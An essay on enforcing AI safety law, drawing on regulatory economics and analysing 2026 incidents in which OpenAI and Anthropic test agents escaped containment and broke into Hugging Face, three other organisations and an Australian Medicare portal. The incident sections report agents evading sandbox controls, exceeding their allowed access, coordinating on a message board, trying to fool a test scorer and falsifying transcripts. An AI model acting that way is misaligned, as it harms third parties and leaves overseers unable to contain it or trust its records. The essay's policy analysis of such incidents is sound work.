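Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to measure their own water pollution and report it every month, so the data cover violations whether or not an inspector visited. In an average month, just over 2 percent of mills exceeded their pollution limits.

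One additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year. In a state with 50 mills, that would mean about four violations a year instead of twelve. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the mill that paid the fine, apparently because they concluded the regulator was serious. An additional inspection reduced violations much less, and formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

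Some of the drop could reflect a wider crackdown that happened to include a fine. The mills might also have lied in their reports, though employees risked prison for doing so. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that reported pollution rose when an inspector was present.

Publicity can have a similar effect on neighbours. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about firms fined at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Firms fined slightly less usually got no press release, although their conduct was probably much the same, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. After a press release, neighbouring workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much.

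Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried about their workers' reactions. That may explain why publicity worked when formal warnings to paper mills, which few outsiders would have noticed, did not. He told the American Economic Association that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect. AI developers have good reason to fear bad publicity because they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. But journalists already follow these companies closely, so a press release would add less than it does for a little-known warehouse.

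Both studies suggest that the first substantial fine on a frontier developer could change the behaviour of all its rivals. If regulators fail to impose one after a clear breach, rivals could conclude that they are unlikely to be fined either.

### Fines that rise for repeat offenders

The Environmental Protection Agency can label repeat air polluters "high priority violators", who face higher fines. This gives a plant a reason to fix a small problem before another one leads to a larger fine.

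Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used plants' past decisions to estimate how much weight their operators gave to avoiding fines, the label and the cost of cleaner equipment. They then simulated penalties that didn't depend on a plant's record. Pollution damage rose by 164 percent when total fines stayed the same, and keeping damage at its old level required 519 percent more in fines. These figures depend on the model being right about how plant operators plan ahead, since the agency never stopped basing penalties on a plant's record.

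Escalating penalties let a regulator deter violations substantially while collecting little in fines, which helps when large fines are politically difficult. New York's RAISE Act also raises its maximum penalty for repeat violations, but only to $3 million. A steeper scale could work well for duties a developer must meet every month, such as keeping safety logs. It would be less effective against a single reckless decision, because a developer with a clean record faces only the lowest penalty, and its first serious violation might cause a catastrophe.

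### Public against private enforcement

Most countries use public regulators and private lawsuits together, so it is hard to tell which works better. The best-known attempts to compare them concern securities law, and they reach opposite conclusions.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked lawyers in 49 countries to describe the rules for selling shares. They scored each country on what companies had to disclose, how easily investors could win damages, and what powers the regulator had. Countries with strong disclosure rules and easy lawsuits had larger stock markets, but the regulator's powers made little difference.

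Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, objected that a regulator's formal powers are a poor guide to how it uses them. They instead measured public enforcement by the regulator's staff and budget, relative to the country's population and economy. This measure predicted the size of stock markets about as well as disclosure rules did, and better than the ease of private lawsuits.

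The two papers therefore disagree largely because one measures regulators' legal powers and the other their staff and budgets. A regulator with broad powers and a dozen employees would look strong in the first study and weak in the second. Neither paper measured fraud, and large stock markets may pay for large regulators rather than result from them. Even so, Jackson and Roe's objection seems right, and it applies to AI, where governments have found it easier to write powers into law than to hire people who can use them.

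Private lawsuits also work better in these comparisons than they would in a catastrophe, because shareholders who lose money know it, can prove how much they lost and can usually find a defendant able to pay.

### Why regulators miss rare disasters

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good example because Congress, prosecutors and accident investigators have all examined it in detail. New software could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

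The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane but relied heavily on Boeing to do so. American law lets the agency delegate much of its checking to a manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Some delegation was sensible because Boeing knew its design far better than the FAA did, but it also left the FAA dependent on what Boeing chose to disclose. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how the software worked.

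Boeing had money at stake in that decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed extra time in a simulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture did not require bribery here, because the people doing the FAA's work had careers at Boeing.

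After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the planes could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA could have learned about the original software from a tip before 2018. Another tip in early 2019 probably would not have helped, because by then the FAA already knew the risk but was unwilling to ground a popular plane.

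That decision was harder because modern airliners crashed so rarely that one accident could still look like bad luck or poor maintenance. A regulator that has seen thousands of safe flights and one crash will hesitate to impose certain, visible costs to prevent a second crash that may never happen. An AI regulator would face the same pressure with even less evidence, because there might not have been an accident yet.

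In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal fine of $243.6 million, about 2 percent of its profit in 2018. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost it more than $20 billion. Boeing stood to lose far more from a disaster than from the FAA's penalties, and it still misjudged the risk. This is a reason not to rely on either penalties or the threat of such losses alone to make companies careful.

### The EU AI Office

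The European Union has gone furthest in setting up a regulator for frontier AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out three powers that increase in force:

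- The office can demand documents and information from a developer.
- If the answers are inadequate, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model, including source code.
- It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market.

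The Commission can enforce these demands with fines. It can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding, which is quicker than proving a breach but depends on officials knowing what to ask for.

The AI Office looks weaker on Jackson and Roe's measure. Its two main enforcement units employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A think tank report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 people worked in the safety unit before enforcement began. Forty is not a trivial number for overseeing half a dozen frontier developers, and the FAA's office for Boeing has a similar number of staff. But the AI Office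 also has to check many smaller companies, and since 2 December it has helped enforce a ban on AI systems that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted some strong researchers but still had no head of safety or lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as the adviser.

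The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office used one set to ask leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Simple requests are voluntary for some AI systems, but Mondaq describes those sent to model providers as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them.

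The answers did not give the office a full picture. In November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that companies had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from tests, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office had therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Neither a request for documents nor a bounty for employees can produce information that the company doesn't have, so a duty to monitor and log what agents do has to come first.

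It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market. On that reading, a developer with a badly secured test breaks no rule until the model escapes, and fines lose much of their advantage over damages. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points to a stricter reading, under which poor preparation could itself be a breach, because Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

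By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any developer under the rules for general-purpose models, or publicly ordered one to change or withdraw a model. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". No fine under California's SB 53 appears to have been made public. The year's most drastic intervention was the US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June.

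Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the Commission took more than a year to issue its first fine under its rules for online platforms. Politics may slow the Commission further. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine on OpenAI could lead to a trade dispute.

### Independent audits

Some American states will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and the federal FRONTIER Act would require the same of larger companies. Auditors can do work that a small agency can't, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too many problems.

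Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. In an experiment on a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other engineers repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for accuracy.

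Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the pollution limit. The factories then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate figures. A state could copy most of these rules for AI at low cost by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again. A second auditor can also rerun an AI safety test, but nobody can measure whether the test would have caught the danger.

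### What tips add, and when they swamp an agency

Tips can help inspectors decide where to look. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate for some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspections that officials aimed at suspected polluters cut pollution about three times as much as random ones would have. The officials' information was still poor, and better information would have cut pollution further.

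An AI regulator needs help from insiders more than most regulators do. Mondaq lists interviews and searches of premises among the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, but for models it lists requests for documents, evaluations and corrective measures. Evaluating a finished model may not reveal that someone switched off the monitoring during training, whereas an engineer who was there can tell the regulator which week of the logs to examine.

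*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) found that American regulators opened cases sooner and won larger penalties when an employee had blown the whistle. Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would lead to larger penalties anyway. The finding is still consistent with tips making a regulator's own work more productive.

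In the running example, a $10 billion fine works only if the chance of detection is at least 15 percent. If inspections and tips each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the breach, neither would be enough alone, but together they would have a 19 percent chance.

Inspections also cover companies whose employees never report anything. A developer that knows its staff will stay silent has no reason to fear tips, so only inspections can deter it. A regulator that cut inspections because it was getting tips for free would lose its ability to deter the companies it most needs to check.

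Tips can also overwhelm a small agency. Suppose an agency can investigate 100 tips a year. Without a bounty, it receives 100 tips, with a 30 percent chance that one comes from an engineer who can prove the developer's breach. A bounty raises that chance to 60 percent but brings in 1,000 tips. The table assumes that quick screening never discards the engineer's tip.

| Situation | Chance that the engineer reports | Tips left to choose from | Detection probability | Expected fine | Takes the precaution? |
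|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 30% | 100 | 30% | $3 billion | Yes |
| Bounty, no screening | 60% | 1,000 | 6% | $0.6 billion | No |
| Bounty, screening leaves 250 | 60% | 250 | 24% | $2.4 billion | Yes |
| Bounty, screening leaves 100 | 60% | 100 | 60% | $6 billion | Yes |

Without screening, the bounty makes the developer less careful. The bounty is better than none only if the agency gets its backlog of tips below 200. The AI Office could be overwhelmed, since the SEC receives about 26,000 tips a year and has a far larger staff.

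Screening tips should be easier for frontier AI than for securities fraud because so few people work on the most capable models. An agency can quickly check whether an informant had access to the training run she describes, and it can refuse awards for tips based on public information. The AI Office already has separate channels for the public, for whistleblowers at AI providers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. That should stop an engineer's warning from getting lost among the public's complaints about chatbots, provided someone qualified reads the whistleblower channel every day. The agency would also need some inspectors whom it never reassigns to tips, however many tips arrive.

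## The AI incidents of 2026 under each regime

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins injured nobody and did modest damage, but they alarmed governments because the agents had got past controls meant to contain them. Three of the cases are documented well enough to compare how each regime would apply.

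### The three cases

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

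Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

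Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. But some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
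- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the board and moving through OpenAI's network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and closed the known holes, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the access.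 One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, another wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped.

The third case began on 18 June, when OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked access to some of the information, the agent broke in. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister's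 office learned of it nine days later.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three victims | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its agents | Anthropic, from old test records | OpenAI, from old test and training records |
| From break-in to the developer telling the victim | 9 days | Up to about three months | 84 days |
| What employees knew before the public | Warning signs from late May | Apparently nothing until the review in late July | The break-in itself, by 12 August |
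| Loss a victim could claim | Investigation and repairs, perhaps the stolen code | Investigation and repairs | Investigation and repairs |
| Rule in force that the developer broke | Possibly California's SB 53 | None clearly | None clearly |

The last two rows are inferences, since no court has decided any of these cases.

### Lawsuits and investigations

By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama sent a subpoena later that month. California opened a formal investigation in September and then issued a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Delaware's subpoena became public on 2 November.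 The state had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, which may give it more influence over the company than other states have (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but does not mean that it broke the law.

A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly plans formal proceedings.

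Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, warned of legal consequences, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. In October, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon apologised to members of the Australian parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

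A nonprofit, not Hugging Face, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach to attract wide attention. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September. It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change how it develops AI. The nonprofit says the breach harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

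That harm is indirect, so the group may struggle to show that it has the right to sue. Hugging Face would be a much stronger plaintiff, but it may not want to sue. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and in September Hugging Face agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI.

### What each regime would charge

Suppose investigation and repairs cost Hugging Face $10 million, Anthropic's victims $1 million each and the Australian government $500,000. These figures are guesses, used only to compare the regimes. The entries in the table are inferences.

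| Regime | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three victims | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $10 million, on strong evidence | $3 million, on fair evidence | $0.5 million, on weaker evidence |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Weil's near-miss damages, if the court finds a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe | $100 million | $100 million in total | $100 million |
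| Regulatory penalty | Perhaps $1 million in California | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Whistleblower award of 30 percent of the penalty | $300,000, if California paid awards | Nothing | Nothing |

### Negligence and strict liability

Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence of negligence, most of it from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI would point out that it had closed the known holes by 7 July and that the agents then found one nobody knew about. Hugging Face would answer that another escape was foreseeable after three warnings in six weeks, even if the route was not.

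It could also point to a precaution that OpenAI already had. After the attack, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. But it could have monitored the test without spoiling the results by using a system that alerted staff without blocking the agents.

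In the Anthropic cases, a court might infer carelessness from the accident itself, as Lior suggested it could when a self-driving car runs a red light. A properly isolated test would not have reached real companies. However, an outside partner helped run the test environment, so the court might divide the blame. A court would have less evidence of carelessness in the Australian case, because the agent was supposed to use the internet and the portal was an old system whose operators had missed the break-in.

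In most American states, all the victims would face a rule that restricts negligence claims for purely financial loss. Stolen code and altered servers may count as property damage, but staff time spent on an investigation may not.

Under strict liability, the victims would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI could no longer defend itself by saying that the hole was unknown, and Australia's claim would be about as strong as Hugging Face's. But the damages would be no larger. Ten million dollars is 0.01 percent of the hypothetical developer's $100 billion of assets, which is too little to give a company much reason to redesign its tests.

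OpenAI did much more than damages of this size would have given it reason to do. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven the attack, and it later delayed its next release. The most likely reasons are alarm inside the company and fear of regulators, customers and bad publicity.

### Near-miss damages

Under Weil's formula, developers pay for the catastrophe that might have happened, so it matters less if the actual losses are small. The Hugging Face breach fits his idea of a near miss well. Agents escaped, cooperated in large numbers and looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts. Weil requires that the same precautions would reduce both the actual harm and the risk of something much worse, as better isolation and monitoring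 would have done at Hugging Face.

But the agents were trying to cheat in an exam, and OpenAI attributes their behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. One jury might put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and award $100 million. Another might put it at 0.2 percent, the figure in Weil's drug-trial example, and award $2 billion. A third might see no catastrophic risk.

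Hanson's formula doesn't need that estimate because it multiplies damages for each warning sign. The Hugging Face agents arguably showed four of his signs, since they acted as agents, could do many kinds of task, used deception and took other people's property. With the values used earlier, OpenAI would owe about $16 billion. The Medicare agent, in an incident that Australia's deputy prime minister called "relatively minor", showed at least the first two signs, for which OpenAI would owe $4 billion.

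The incidents do support Weil on one point, his guess that near misses might be common. Anthropic alone found three in a few months. If the hypothetical developer had three near misses a year and its $2 billion precaution halved them, a charge of $1 billion per near miss would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile. With one near miss every ten years, the charge had to be $30 billion. This assumes that the precaution that stops agents from leaving their test environments also halves the risk of catastrophe, and we can't tell from the incidents whether it would.

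### Fines

It is hard to say which rule OpenAI and Anthropic broke. Nobody at either company seems to have wanted the agents to attack outsiders, so the companies probably lacked the intent that federal hacking law generally requires.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California could argue that the falsified transcripts qualify. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than OpenAI, and that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Whether the state could also fine OpenAI for failing to follow its published safety plan would depend on what the plan promised about internal tests.

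Either breach would cost at most $1 million. California's general law against unfair business practices allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so even if a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation, the total would be $1.75 million. The European ceiling of 3 percent of turnover is high enough to matter, but the Commission gained the power to impose such fines on 2 August, after all three sets of break-ins, and OpenAI would probably contest a fine for earlier conduct.

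The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule might have achieved more than the fine for breaking it. If the rule's 72-hour deadline had been in force and the events of 27 June had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report them to the government by 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face. An official could then have asked why the test was still running.

In Australia, OpenAI's delay in disclosing the break-in caused as much anger as the break-in itself. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay. But data breach laws mostly cover personal information, and the agent apparently took none, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone.

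### Would an award have helped?

In the Hugging Face case, an employee who went to the authorities on 27 June would have had no clear violation to report, and so no claim to a whistleblower award. Employees saw warning signs up to six weeks before the attack, but these were mostly agents misbehaving on OpenAI's own computers, which is not an offence.

She might not have had legal protection either. Sayidali and colleagues use this example and find it unclear whether current law would protect an employee who warned the government about the risk beforehand. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and SB 53 protects only warnings about catastrophic dangers.

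The staff who saw the signs do not seem to have hidden them. OpenAI reports that the leaders who handle incidents did not understand in early July how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A clear internal rule, such as stopping any test in which agents leave their sandbox, would have addressed this problem more directly than a bounty.

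No employee appears to have known about the Anthropic cases before late July. If that is right, an award could not have made a difference until then. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed Australia 29 days after it recorded the break-in internally. An award could have removed some or all of that delay, but only if the law had set a deadline for telling victims and paid for tips about missed deadlines.

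### The Senate hearing

Hawley, who chaired the hearing on 30 September, wanted developers to pay for faulty products as other manufacturers do. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and Murphy then introduced their bill on hacking by AI agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, focused more on disclosure. He told senators that agents now work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he wanted companies and the government to publish more about dangerous abilities, safeguards and incidents.

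Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, recommended placing evaluators inside the companies and preserving the reasoning that agents write as they work, according to Roll Call. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge AI companies signed at the White House the day before, on the grounds that a company could stop being morally bound. The senators did not agree on what to do next.

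Hawley's proposal and Painter's can work against each other, because the more a company has to pay for an incident, the less it will want to publish about it. Almost everything known about these three cases comes from the developers. OpenAI's report gives the dates on which its staff saw warning signs. Those dates would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so the company's lawyers may well advise a shorter report next time.

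### Penalties and self-reporting

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions, because a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also set the limits of their investigation, which excluded the company's earlier training incidents and its own response, and it could remove non-public information from the report.

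So far, legal threats have not stopped companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI published its long report three weeks after the letter from the 15 attorneys general, and Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems. But fines in the low millions give a company little reason to keep quiet, while fines large enough to deter dangerous conduct would give it a strong one.

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or cancels the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own breach. American aviation has used one for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime. The Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the fine for companies that find a violation in their own audits, report it within 21 days and correct it. The agency can still recover the money they saved by breaking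 the rule.

The case for doing the same with AI is strongest when nobody else would find the breach. Suppose the hypothetical developer skips its precaution, the fine for doing so is $10 billion, and the chance of detection is 10 percent. The developer expects to pay $1 billion on average if it stays silent and $10 billion if it confesses, so it stays silent. It will confess only if the law cuts its fine below $1 billion. This discount doesn't weaken deterrence, because the developer already expected to pay only $1 billion.

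However, the developer saves $1.5 billion a year by skipping the precaution, so at a 10 percent detection probability it still breaks the rule. If bounties and inspections raised the probability to 50 percent, staying silent would cost the developer $5 billion on average. The law could then charge it $4.9 billion if it confessed, and the developer would have a reason both to confess and to take the precaution. A safe harbour therefore works better when employees might report first. Antitrust authorities rely on the same fear of being reported when they spare the first member of a cartel to confess.

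The main objection to a safe harbour is that a developer could keep running badly secured tests and report each escape for a small, predictable fee. Regulators can limit this by excluding reckless conduct and repeat incidents. But they most need to hear about repeated small escapes, so it would be better to raise the fee each time than to withdraw the discount altogether.

Critics can also object that the company chooses what to disclose. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into whether agents deceived people and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. A safe harbour could make such an investigation a condition of the discount and require the company to keep its logs. It should also leave victims free to claim damages, since they did not agree to waive their claims.

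A safe harbour does not help if a company never looks for incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI found the break-ins at Anthropic's three victims and at Medicare only because they searched through huge numbers of old records. A company that feared what it might find could delay such a search, so the law would have to require regular reviews as well as reward honest reports.

With a 15-day deadline, Anthropic would probably have qualified for the discount, because it told its victims within about a week of starting its review. OpenAI would have a weak claim in the Hugging Face case, since the victim had already announced the breach and found traces of OpenAI's systems through its own investigation. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by two weeks. A large enough discount would have given it a reason to write to the Australian government by 27 August.
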